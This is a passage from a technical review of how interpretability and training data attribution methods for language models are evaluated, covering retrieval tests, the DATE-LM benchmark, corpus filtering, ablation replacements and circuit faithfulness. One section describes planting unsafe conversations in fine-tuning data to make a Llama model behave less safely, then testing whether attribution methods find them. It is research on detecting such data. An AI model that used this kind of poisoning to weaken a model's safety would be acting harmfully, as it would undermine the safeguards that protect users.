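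The results do not prove that TrackStar picks the right passages, though. Its advantage on the tail-patch test may come partly from using gradients, and some of the passages it picks look like errors. For the query about the city where Cadillac was formed, its top passage advertised a podcast about comics and video games. Chang and colleagues suspect that long or repetitive passages can score highly because many weak matches add up. They also found that TrackStar's top passages stated the facts more often as models became larger and were trained for longer, so the two tests may disagree less for more capable models.

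Ruis and colleagues found a sharper contrast between facts and reasoning. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for their influence on the answers of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. For each question, they then looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents.

For factual questions, they found the answer in the top 500 documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. These rates are hard to interpret as accuracy, because they had chosen the questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and they measured influence on the model's own answer. For mathematical questions, they found the answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Documents outside the top 500 contained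 answers to some of the steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the answers were not simply missing from the data.

The influential documents for mathematics questions often showed a method rather than the answer. For each of the 20 questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included code or a formula for calculating slopes. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others. This correlation was mostly absent for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. If the models learned a general procedure from such documents, a retrieval test that searched for the final number would reject a correct explanation.

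Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the pretraining data, so they could have missed rare but more important documents that contain the answers. They consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, but their fine-tuning experiment cannot rule it out.

### Ranking planted examples

In an error-finding test, researchers put known bad examples into the training data, train the model, and check whether an attribution method ranks those examples near the top. They don't remove anything afterwards. Researchers can also use mislabelled examples, as Bae and colleagues did in a test on handwritten digits.

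In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) mixed fewer than 100 unsafe conversations into 10,000 ordinary ones and confirmed that training on them made models behave less safely. The attribution methods then ranked all the conversations by their influence on other unsafe exchanges. Each method's score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every planted conversation ranks above every ordinary one.

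With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, representation similarity scored 0.989. When the researchers added safe conversations in which the assistant refused a harmful request, the score fell to 0.585. The score for LESS, a gradient method, fell from 0.627 to 0.372. The methods had partly been detecting the topic or style of the conversations. The score for WildGuard, a safety classifier that uses only the text and not the trained model, barely changed, from 0.827 to 0.817. A good text classifier can therefore pass this test without explaining anything about the model.

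Testing whether a method ranks planted examples high can count a correct explanation as wrong if those examples had no effect on the output being explained. A model may give an unsafe answer because of its pretraining, for example, and an accurate method would then rank the planted conversations low. Jiao and colleagues partly address this by removing the 30 conversations that LESS ranked highest and retraining the model, which made it safer. This confirms that the conversations as a group affected the model's safety overall, but not that each one affected the answer to each query.

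Planting facts in the training data gives researchers better control over the cause. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value. The function names and values were new tokens, so only the fine-tuning documents could have taught the facts. For each query, the researchers measured what share of the *n* documents teaching the fact ranked in the top *n*.

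TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when only one taught each fact, but its list contained less than 10% of the right documents when 50 differently worded ones did. The score of EK-FAC, a method that approximates the curvature one layer at a time, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the queries reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout, because each function's name appeared both in the query and in the documents about it.

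Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how gradient methods score a document. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss on that token is

(1 − p) × the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)].

If the model has learned a fact so well that p = 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient is only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The tokens that state the fact then contribute little to the document's score, and averaging over the whole document dilutes them further. Switching to log-odds and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the performance of one simple gradient method from 0.01 to 1.00 on a dataset with distractors.

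They then checked part of this result by retraining. Using FTRACE-TREX, an existing collection of facts, they removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. When they removed the most documents, switching to log-odds increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Using log-odds and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens increased the drop from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Averaging only the top tokens made little difference here, so its benefit may depend on the kind of document. These removals show that some poor results on retrieval tests come from real errors in the influence scores, as well as from differences between stating a fact and teaching it.

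### Splitting the corpus by a known property

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, brought retraining back for pretrained models, with one large removal for each property in place of many small ones. Their test has three steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and split the training corpus into sentences with the property and sentences without it.
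2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another only on the sentences without the property. Keep the queries that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
3. Check whether influence scores for those queries rank the removed sentences highly.

The second step supplies what a retrieval test lacks, which is evidence that the behaviour came from the sentences that count as correct.

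Sindlinger and colleagues tested models with the GPT-2 architecture, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. The tests covered four grammatical phenomena, using pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

They also tested facts from BEAR, a set of 7,731 relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The model had to rank the right answer above all the alternatives in three phrasings. They used only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences. This left 601 facts in the main corpus, so they trained another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, where 3,221 facts met this requirement.

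Filtering clearly reduced accuracy on grammar. With 5.6 billion training tokens, accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the two largest training sets, filtering reduced accuracy to about chance or below for every phenomenon except "there" sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some of these sentences.

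Facts were harder to isolate. Filtering lowered accuracy from 18.8% to 15.1% on the main corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. The full model answered correctly on only 52 and 261 facts, respectively, that the filtered model got wrong. The totals imply that about 30 and 160 other facts were answered correctly only by the filtered model. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the loss of competing answers. Removing sentences about Warsaw, for example, can help a model choose Prague as the Czech capital. Training noise may also have contributed, since they used one seed and the two models were trained on their data in different orders. If so, some of the 52 and 261 facts may have been lost by chance.

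In the third step, the researchers compared three methods that treat curvature differently. GradSim leaves it out, TrackStar estimates it from compressed gradients, and K-FAC approximates it layer by layer. They used each method to score a sample of about 5 million training sentences. To focus on the property, they subtracted each sentence's influence on the wrong version of the query from its influence on the right version. The table gives the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property, for the 5.6-billion-token model and the Wikipedia model.

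| Property | Right and wrong versions | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | There are few / all cars | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Question word order (wh-islands) | Which girls ran / ran girls? | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / herself | Up to 30% | 100% |
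| Facts, main corpus | Right and wrong answer | Up to 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Right and wrong answer | Up to 26% | Lower |

Influence scores recover the property, but unevenly. The figures for facts are better than they look, because few of the 5 million sentences mention both names and a random list would contain almost none. BM25 probably scores perfectly on reflexives because the two versions differ only in "himself" and "herself", so a keyword search returns sentences with the right pronoun.

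People who want an explanation usually have only the model's output, with no wrong version whose influence scores they could subtract. Ranking training examples by their influence on the right version alone gave similar results for "there" sentences, question word order and facts, but the subtraction was essential for reflexives and negative polarity items.

Sindlinger and colleagues next examined the sentences that ranked highest with K-FAC but lacked the property. For grammar, most were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. In another count, 22% were fragments without a verb, such as a place and a date. The researchers attribute the fragments' high ranking to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives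 a single name more weight in a very short text. Between 4% and 9% stated the same relation for a different answer.

The filtered model failed the queries even though the related sentences for grammar stayed in its training data, so those sentences were not sufficient on their own. They may still have contributed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite concurrent work by Dai and colleagues, who found that removing influential sentences their grammatical filters had not matched lowered accuracy more than removing as many random sentences. For facts, the test does not show whether single-name sentences are sufficient, because the filter also removed sentences with only one of the two names if that name appeared fewer than 30,000 times in the corpus.

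K-FAC was the best of the three methods on all four grammatical phenomena, TrackStar was slightly better on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest.

The design assumes that the property occurs in separate training examples that a filter can find. Sindlinger and colleagues call this an idealisation, since a model may also learn a construction by combining evidence from many sentences that lack it. To make the assumption more plausible, they chose phenomena that depend on particular words or rare sentence types. Filtering had a small effect for facts, which suggests that the assumption holds less well for them. The test also gives a method full credit for listing any removed sentence that has the property. Retraining shows that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but a method could score well by listing sentences that had no effect individually.

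### How far benchmarks agree

DATE-LM's three tasks are choosing training data, finding unsafe examples and tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, to make keyword search less effective at tracing facts. The table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Recall@50 is the share of supporting documents that appear in the top 50. Grad-Dot takes the dot product of the two gradients, and Grad-Sim does the same after scaling them to equal length.

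| Method | Tracing facts, recall@50 | Finding unsafe examples | Finding unsafe examples among refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.625 | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Grad-Sim | 0.626 | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.491 | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.226 | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| BM25 | 0.313 | – | – |

No method was best on every task. In the data selection task, the best method for a 1-billion-parameter model changed between an early and a later stage of training. The best method beat random selection by only about one percentage point in average accuracy.

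Other benchmarks reverse some of these rankings. BM25 lost to most methods here, but it beat TrackStar at finding facts in the tests by Chang and colleagues and did well on the invented facts. Yu and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks differ in training data, queries and tasks all at once, so nobody can tell which difference causes the conflict. Representation similarity did very well in DATE-LM but was weak in all of Yu and colleagues' settings. On GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.01 for representation similarity and 0.34 for LoRIF. A method can therefore be among the best at finding relevant documents but almost useless for predicting the results of retraining.

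Benchmarks also differ in what a method can examine. *DataDignity* (2026) trains models on invented encyclopedia articles and tests whether a method can identify the source article for each answer. The benchmark includes confusing "anti-documents" that never count as correct. A method receives the answer and the candidate documents, so it can succeed by matching text without examining the model's weights.

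Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared how 12 methods rank training documents. They tested 35 fine-tuned models, with 1,000 training documents for each. Rankings from gradients barely correlated with rankings from text-embedding models like Gecko. This held across model families and sizes.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for methods that used the same kind of information. For methods that used different kinds, it exceeded 0.65 only when one compared words and the other compared embeddings. They suggest that agreement on pairs could explain why different methods often perform similarly on benchmarks. Their figures give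 this limited support, partly because the test allows the predicted order to be reversed, so a method that ranked every document in the opposite order to another would still score perfectly.

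## Switching off one model component

A researcher can test an explanation that names part of a network by switching that part off in the trained model and running the model again. This takes far less compute than retraining, so it is practical even for large language models. Researchers call it ablation, but they also use that word for a different test.

Narendra and colleagues worked with image classifiers and treated filters as the components. A filter scans an image for one visual pattern, such as an edge at a particular angle, and outputs a grid of numbers showing where the pattern occurs. They use "standard ablation" to mean removing a component and retraining the network. They also ask what would happen if the component's response were set to zero in the trained network.

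Retraining without the filter tests whether a network could do without it, while switching it off tests whether this network uses it. Suppose two filters could each learn to detect whiskers, but only the first one did. Setting the first filter to zero stops the classifier recognising cats. If the network is retrained without that filter, the second can learn to detect whiskers, and accuracy may not change. A researcher who relied on retraining would then wrongly conclude that the first filter had little to do with the original network's answers.

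The explanation "these attention heads made it say Mary" is about one trained network, so switching the heads off in that network is the appropriate test. Retraining without those heads is more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether the next network needs as many, but it adds training noise because all the other weights change too.

### A causal model that predicts the effect of removing a filter

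Narendra and colleagues estimated the importance of filters without retraining. They reduced each filter's grid to a single number, the square root of the sum of its squared values. For each filter, they fitted a regression that predicts this number from those of all the filters in the previous layer. While collecting data, they also zeroed random sets of 10% of a layer's filters so that the data would include interventions. Together, the regressions form a causal model of the network. To estimate the effect of switching off a filter, one sets its number to zero and uses the regressions to calculate the rest.

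As a check, they compared the accuracy of the causal models with that of the real networks on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Causal model | Real network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.902 | 0.910 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.727 | 0.924 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.830 | 0.706 |

They call these results satisfactory, but only the VGG19 figures are close. The causal model of LeNet-5 is more accurate than LeNet-5 itself. This is also a failure, because a good copy would make the same mistakes. The two must disagree on at least 12% of the images.

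All the filters were on in this comparison, so it does not test the causal models' predictions about removal. The paper ranks VGG19's filters by how far the causal model's accuracy falls without each one, but it does not compare this ranking with the effect of zeroing the same filters in VGG19. That check would take one run over the test images for each filter, with no retraining. The causal model predicts the effect of setting a filter to zero, so finding out whether a network could learn to do without the filter would still require retraining.

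### What to put in place of the activation

Switching off a component means replacing its activation with another value, such as zero. In a transformer, every attention head and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out that zeroing such a component is therefore equivalent to deleting it. But the other layers were trained with the component in place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral.

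The main alternatives are these:

- Noise ablation adds random numbers to the activation.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation uses its activation on another input, picked at random.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the lowest loss on the task.

| Replacement | What it destroys | What it keeps | False information it may add |
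|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | All information about the input, and any constant that later layers rely on | Nothing | A value far outside the component's normal range |
| Noise | Some information about the input, and more of it if the noise is larger | The rest of the information | Random deviations, which can be abnormally large |
| Mean | Whatever distinguishes one input from another | Whatever the reference inputs have in common | A blend that no single input would produce |
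| Resample | Whatever is specific to the current input | The usual size and form of the activation | Details of the other input |
| Optimal | Whatever distinguishes one input from another | The constant that suits the task best | As little as any constant can add |

For mean and resample ablation, the researcher must also choose the reference inputs. If they are all sentences about two people in a shop, the average activation still carries information about that scenario. Averaging over general text removes that information too.

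Resampling can also use a matched input that differs from the current one only in the detail under study, such as the names. Researchers often call this counterfactual ablation. It avoids disrupting the model with an unrelated sentence, but it works only for tasks where someone can construct such pairs. Because the replacement depends on the current input, it may still carry some information that helps the model.

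### A component that outputs 9 or 11

Suppose a component outputs 9 on half of the inputs and 11 on the other half. Later layers subtract 10, which gives the right answers, −1 and +1. The table shows the mean squared error after each kind of ablation.

| Replacement | Output when the answer is −1 | Output when the answer is +1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Zero | −10 | −10 | 101 |
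| Added noise with standard deviation 1 | Near −1 | Near +1 | 1 |
| Mean, which is 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Resample from both cases | −1 or +1 | −1 or +1 | 2 |
| Optimal constant, also 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The component and the later layers are the same in every row, and only the replacement value changes. The component still seems a hundred times more important under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

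If A is a replacement chosen without regard to the input, the mean squared error is

1 + (average of A − 10)² + variance of A.

The 1 is the error from losing the information about which answer is right. The other terms are the error added by the replacement itself. Zero adds 100 because it is 10 away from the normal average. Resampling adds 1 because its values vary at random, so half the time it supplies the wrong answer at full strength.

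Noise and mean ablation have the same error here, but mean ablation removes all the information, while the noisy output still has the correct sign 84% of the time. A single score from noise ablation therefore cannot show how much information the noise destroyed.

Mean ablation can also mislead. Suppose a component outputs −3 or +3, later layers square the result, and the right answer is always 9. The average output is 0, so mean ablation gives an answer of 0 and a squared error of 81. Resampling replaces the output with −3 or +3, either of which gives the right answer. The later layers do not use the difference between −3 and +3, so mean ablation wrongly suggests that the component carries important information about the input.

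### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) argue that a component's importance should be measured by how well the model could have performed without it. They distinguish two ways a replacement can harm performance. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing adds false information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or process it in a way it never processed any training input. In the 9-or-11 example, the harm from deletion is 1 under both zero ablation and resampling, but the harm from spoofing is 100 under zero ablation and 1 under resampling.

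To minimise spoofing, they use the constant a* that gives the lowest average loss on the task. They measure loss against the full model's predictions, so the unaltered model has the lowest possible loss.

A short proof shows that no other replacement chosen without regard to the input can do better on average. Let g(a) be the average loss when the constant a replaces the activation. If a method draws its replacement A at random, independently of the input, its average loss is the average of g(A). An average cannot be lower than the smallest value that goes into it, so

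average of g(A) ≥ g(a*).

This covers zero, mean and ordinary resample ablation, but not noise or matched inputs, because their replacements can carry information about the current input. If a covered method causes more loss than the best constant, the extra loss must come from spoofing, since the best constant carries no more information about the input than that method's replacements do.

There is no formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the average activation and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses up to 1,000 such steps, ending early if the loss on held-out examples stops improving. It minimises the ordinary language-modelling loss on the task data instead of the difference from the original model. A constant chosen that way could correct some of the original model's mistakes, which would make the component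 look less important.

Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 small with sentences like the one about Mary and John. They ablated each attention head and MLP layer separately and measured how much the loss rose. The second column below gives the increase under optimal ablation as a share of the increase under each method, for the median component. The third gives the rank correlation between each method's results and those from matched inputs with different names.

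| Method | Optimal ablation's effect as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with matched inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched inputs | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation raised the loss about nine times as much as optimal ablation. By the argument above, the difference is entirely spoofing. The correlations show that the choice of ablation method also changes how components rank in importance, especially for zero ablation. Optimal ablation agrees closely with the results from matched inputs. This is some evidence in its favour because matched inputs are designed to avoid confusing the model, although they are not an independent standard of truth.

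Optimal ablation measures only what a component contributes beyond a constant. If a component outputs 10 on every input and later layers subtract 10, replacing its output with the best constant changes nothing, while replacing it with zero gives a squared error of 100. Finding no effect is the right result when testing whether the component carries information about the input, but it would be the wrong result when testing whether later layers depend on the component's output to work properly.

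### Activations the network never produces

Spoofing is hardest to interpret when the replacement puts the network into a state that no normal input would cause. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study how often altering activations does this, and when it matters, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*.

Grant and colleagues show that even replacing one normal value with another can put a model in an abnormal state. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and normal inputs produce any pair of values within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. Taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle, although each value is normal on its own. They prove that enough such swaps will always produce abnormal combinations unless every combination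 of normal values is itself normal. Resampling a single attention head can therefore create a state that the model never reaches by itself.

They also measured the problem in language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested three operations:

- adding the average difference between two kinds of input to an activation
- rebuilding an activation with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes activations using a small number of features
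- swapping learned directions between two inputs with distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for directions that carry a chosen piece of information

They measured how far the altered activations were from normal ones using the Earth Mover's Distance, which is closely related to the Wasserstein distance. For all three operations, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of normal activations. None of the three is a standard ablation, but the same measurement would work for ablated models.

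An abnormal activation is harmless if its difference from a normal one doesn't affect later layers. For example, if a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, adding a change v has no effect when Wv = 0, because W(h + v) = Wh. The change can cause problems if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs.

Grant and colleagues give an example with three units whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score means the input belongs to class A. The researcher subtracts the average activation for class B from the average for class A, then adds the difference to two class B inputs to see whether this makes the network answer A.

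| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network classifies both altered inputs as A, as the researcher hoped. But it classifies the first as A only through unit 3, which is inactive on all four normal inputs, so the first result is not evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

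An alteration can also have no visible effect in the tested cases but change the answer in others. In an extended version of the example, the altered input gives the answer A in one context and C in another, although no normal input gives C in either context. No finite set of tests can rule this out for every context.

### Keeping activations close to normal

One remedy is to move the altered activation to the nearest mixture of normal class A activations. In the example, the score then falls to 0, which removes the false success. However, the nearest mixture is the average of the two normal class A activations, and the network does not classify that average as A either. A mixture of normal activations can differ from what later layers normally receive as much as any other replacement does, so the score of 0 does not show what the network does with a real class A input.

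Grant and colleagues also modify DAS by adding a penalty for moving away from normal activations that carry the intended information. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the Earth Mover's Distance without reducing accuracy. In a small artificial classification task, the distance was 0.032 for ordinary DAS, which learns only from whether the network gives the intended answers, and 0.007 for a version that learned only from the penalty. Directions learned with smaller distances also tended to work better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues warn that staying closer to normal activations reduces but does not eliminate the risk of activating hidden pathways. They recommend reporting the distance and testing each intervention in several contexts.

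Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from normal activations can identify the misleading results. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. The researchers then altered activations to change a pronoun from "he" to "she" or a verb from singular to plural, or the reverse. They disabled the hidden pathways to see which successful changes had depended on them.

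Liu and Chen scored each detection method by the probability that it ranks a random misleading success above a random genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, two common measures of distance from normal activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, because the misleading successes were usually closer to normal than the genuine ones. They suggest that a small change can be enough to activate a hidden pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

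Their alternative test reruns the altered model but keeps each MLP neuron in the later layers within the range it shows on normal inputs with the same answer. If much of the model's preference for that answer disappears, the answer probably depended on abnormal activity. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed neurons outside their normal ranges. Some of that success was built in, because for one type of pathway the test turns off the planted neurons almost directly.

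The test was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal, with scores between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Comparing the neurons' joint activity with similar normal cases raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of these settings, but the score for pronouns in the largest model was 0.48.

Liu and Chen also penalized abnormal activity in later layers while DAS searched for a direction. In GPT-2 small, this reduced the share of successful pronoun changes that relied mainly on obvious planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. But when they barred DAS from using the model's genuine signal, nearly all the remaining successes came from planted pathways despite the penalty.

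The results were more reassuring in models without planted pathways. With standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. The same test detected 80% to 94% of such misleading successes in the modified models, so it would probably have found them if they were common. But it detected at most 2.6% of misleading successes that relied only on abnormal combinations, so those could still be common. The study did not test zero ablation, which moves activations further from normal than many of these interventions.

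### When the choice of replacement changes the result

García-Carrasco and colleagues found a large difference between zero and mean ablation when they looked for the smallest part of GPT-2 small that could do a task. In one task, the model had to complete a three-letter acronym, such as CEO for "Chief Executive Officer". They ablated each component in turn, from the last layer to the first, and permanently removed any whose ablation changed the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold.

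With the same threshold, zero ablation usually left a larger model than mean ablation. The researchers could remove only about 20% of the weights with zero ablation before accuracy collapsed, not counting the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers, but removed 33% with mean ablation while accuracy stayed at 100%. This smaller model kept all its MLP layers but only two of its 144 attention heads. The researchers think zero ablation is more likely to make later components operate outside their normal conditions, so more components seem necessary.

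This supports the concern about zero ablation, but the two kinds of reduced model are not equivalent, because mean ablation replaces each removed head's output with a fixed average. The result shows that two heads are enough to handle the differences between these prompts, but not that the model could work without the average contribution of the other 142.

Li and Subramani found much closer agreement when they ablated groups of components in five models on six tasks. The drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for groups of attention heads and MLP layers. For groups of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they selected the neurons. These correlations are for accuracy, so they do not rule out differences in how much the loss rises. Ablating a large group can also reduce accuracy to near zero under either method, which makes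 the two methods agree. These results are therefore compatible with the weaker agreement that Li and Janson found for single components in GPT-2 small, where they measured loss.

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) report a case in which three replacements gave identical results. The task was off-by-one addition, where a prompt gives examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asks for 3 + 3. A model that follows the pattern answers 7. With 16 examples, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time.

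Ye and colleagues had traced the extra 1 mainly to six of the model's 672 attention heads. They first replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on a version of the prompt with ordinary sums. They then tried zeros, and finally average outputs from 100 prompts of ordinary addition. Each time, the model gave the ordinary sum instead of the off-by-one answer in 100% of cases. Replacing the outputs of six random heads in the first way made little difference.

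The model got every ordinary sum right, so the replacements are unlikely to have simply disrupted it with abnormal activations, which should have caused assorted errors. The explanation also predicted the specific change that occurred, which makes this test stronger than one that only measures a fall in performance.

Despite this agreement, the three replacements could still have had different effects inside the model, because accuracy measures only which answer scored highest. In the 9-or-11 example, zero ablation and resampling have errors of 101 and 2, but both put the output on the correct side of zero half the time. The logits for 6 and 7 could likewise have differed between replacements without changing the accuracy.

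The agreement probably also depended on taking the average over ordinary addition prompts. Every off-by-one prompt requires the model to add 1, so an average over those prompts would probably have preserved the instruction to add 1. Mean ablation might then have made the six heads look unimportant.

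## Testing a circuit by switching off the rest of the model

For off-by-one addition, Gemma-2 needs the six heads that Ye and colleagues switched off, but those heads may not be enough on their own. Researchers who explain a behaviour by naming a circuit make the stronger claim that the circuit is enough. A circuit is a set of components and connections that supposedly carries out a particular task. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside it and run the model again. Circuit faithfulness is how closely the model's behaviour on the task then matches its original behaviour.

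### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues found the most studied circuit in a language model, a set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John at the store. They call the task indirect object identification because "Mary" is the indirect object when John gives the drink to Mary. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

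They searched for the circuit backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced only its direct contribution to the logits with the value from a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured the change in the logit difference. They then looked in the same way for heads that influence the ones they had found. The main heads carry out three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads detect, at the second "John", that this name has already appeared.
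2. Four inhibition heads pass this information to the end of the sentence and turn later heads away from "John".
3. Three name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Separate checks on the weights support the third step. When Wang and colleagues passed a name through a name-mover head, that name was among the top five predictions over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The circuit also includes heads that make the right answer less likely, and backup heads that take over when the name movers are switched off.

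The sufficiency test ran the model on ordinary sentences and replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over three-name sentences, calculated separately for each template. The circuit includes each of its heads only at particular token positions, so the test also replaced those heads' outputs at all other positions. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's difference.

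This test left all the MLP layers running, so it switched off only part of the rest of the model. The model could not do the task at all when every MLP layer after the first was ablated. The 87% therefore shows that the 26 heads are nearly enough when the MLP layers are also running.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F(X) is the average logit difference when only the components in X are left on. K is a set of circuit components to remove, and M \ K is the model without them.

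- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every K in C.
- Minimality: for every component v in C, there should be some K in the rest of C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Suppose a model consists of heads A, B and D. A and B can each produce the right answer alone, and D does nothing. F is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

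| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and D | Yes | Yes | No |

The circuit containing only A is faithful because A is enough to produce the right answer. But if K is A, removing K leaves the circuit empty, while the model still has B and answers correctly. The difference is 1, so the circuit fails the completeness test because it leaves out B. The circuit of A, B and D is the whole model, which is always faithful and complete, but it fails the minimality test because D is idle. The minimality formula needs the set K because removing A has no effect while B is still on. Removing A changes the result only when B is also removed.

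If K is empty, the completeness formula reduces to the faithfulness formula, so every complete circuit is faithful. Faithfulness is still the more common test because it needs only one ablation. A full test of completeness would have to check every possible set K, and a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million of them, even counting by heads alone.

Wang and colleagues could check only some of these sets. The differences were small when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. But when they built up K one component at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference, so their circuit is incomplete. The circuit did better on minimality, since each component changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some K.

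They also tested a naive circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for their own circuit, so a researcher who measured only faithfulness would have preferred it. But removing random sets or whole classes of heads quickly showed that the naive circuit was incomplete. Under the harder search for K, both circuits failed by similar amounts.

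Later papers often use the same words for different formulas. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the average score on the task and m(∅) is the score with everything ablated. Completeness there measures what is left after ablating the circuit itself. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. This version of completeness would reject A alone in the example, but it checks only the case where K is the entire circuit. It could miss the kind of set that caused the indirect-object circuit to fail.

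### Six choices that define a test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any such test:

- Granularity: the units can be layers, heads, neurons or smaller features.
- Component type: the ablation can apply to nodes, edges or whole paths.
- Value: the replacement can be zero, noise, a mean or a resampled activation.
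- Token positions: the test can treat all positions alike or distinguish those that the circuit specifies.
- Direction: the researcher can damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one.
- Set: the change can apply to the circuit or to everything outside it.

One can draw a transformer as a graph with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one, because the residual stream carries each component's output to all later components. Node ablation replaces a component's output for all later components, while edge ablation replaces it for only one of them. Path ablation is even more specific, but it is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

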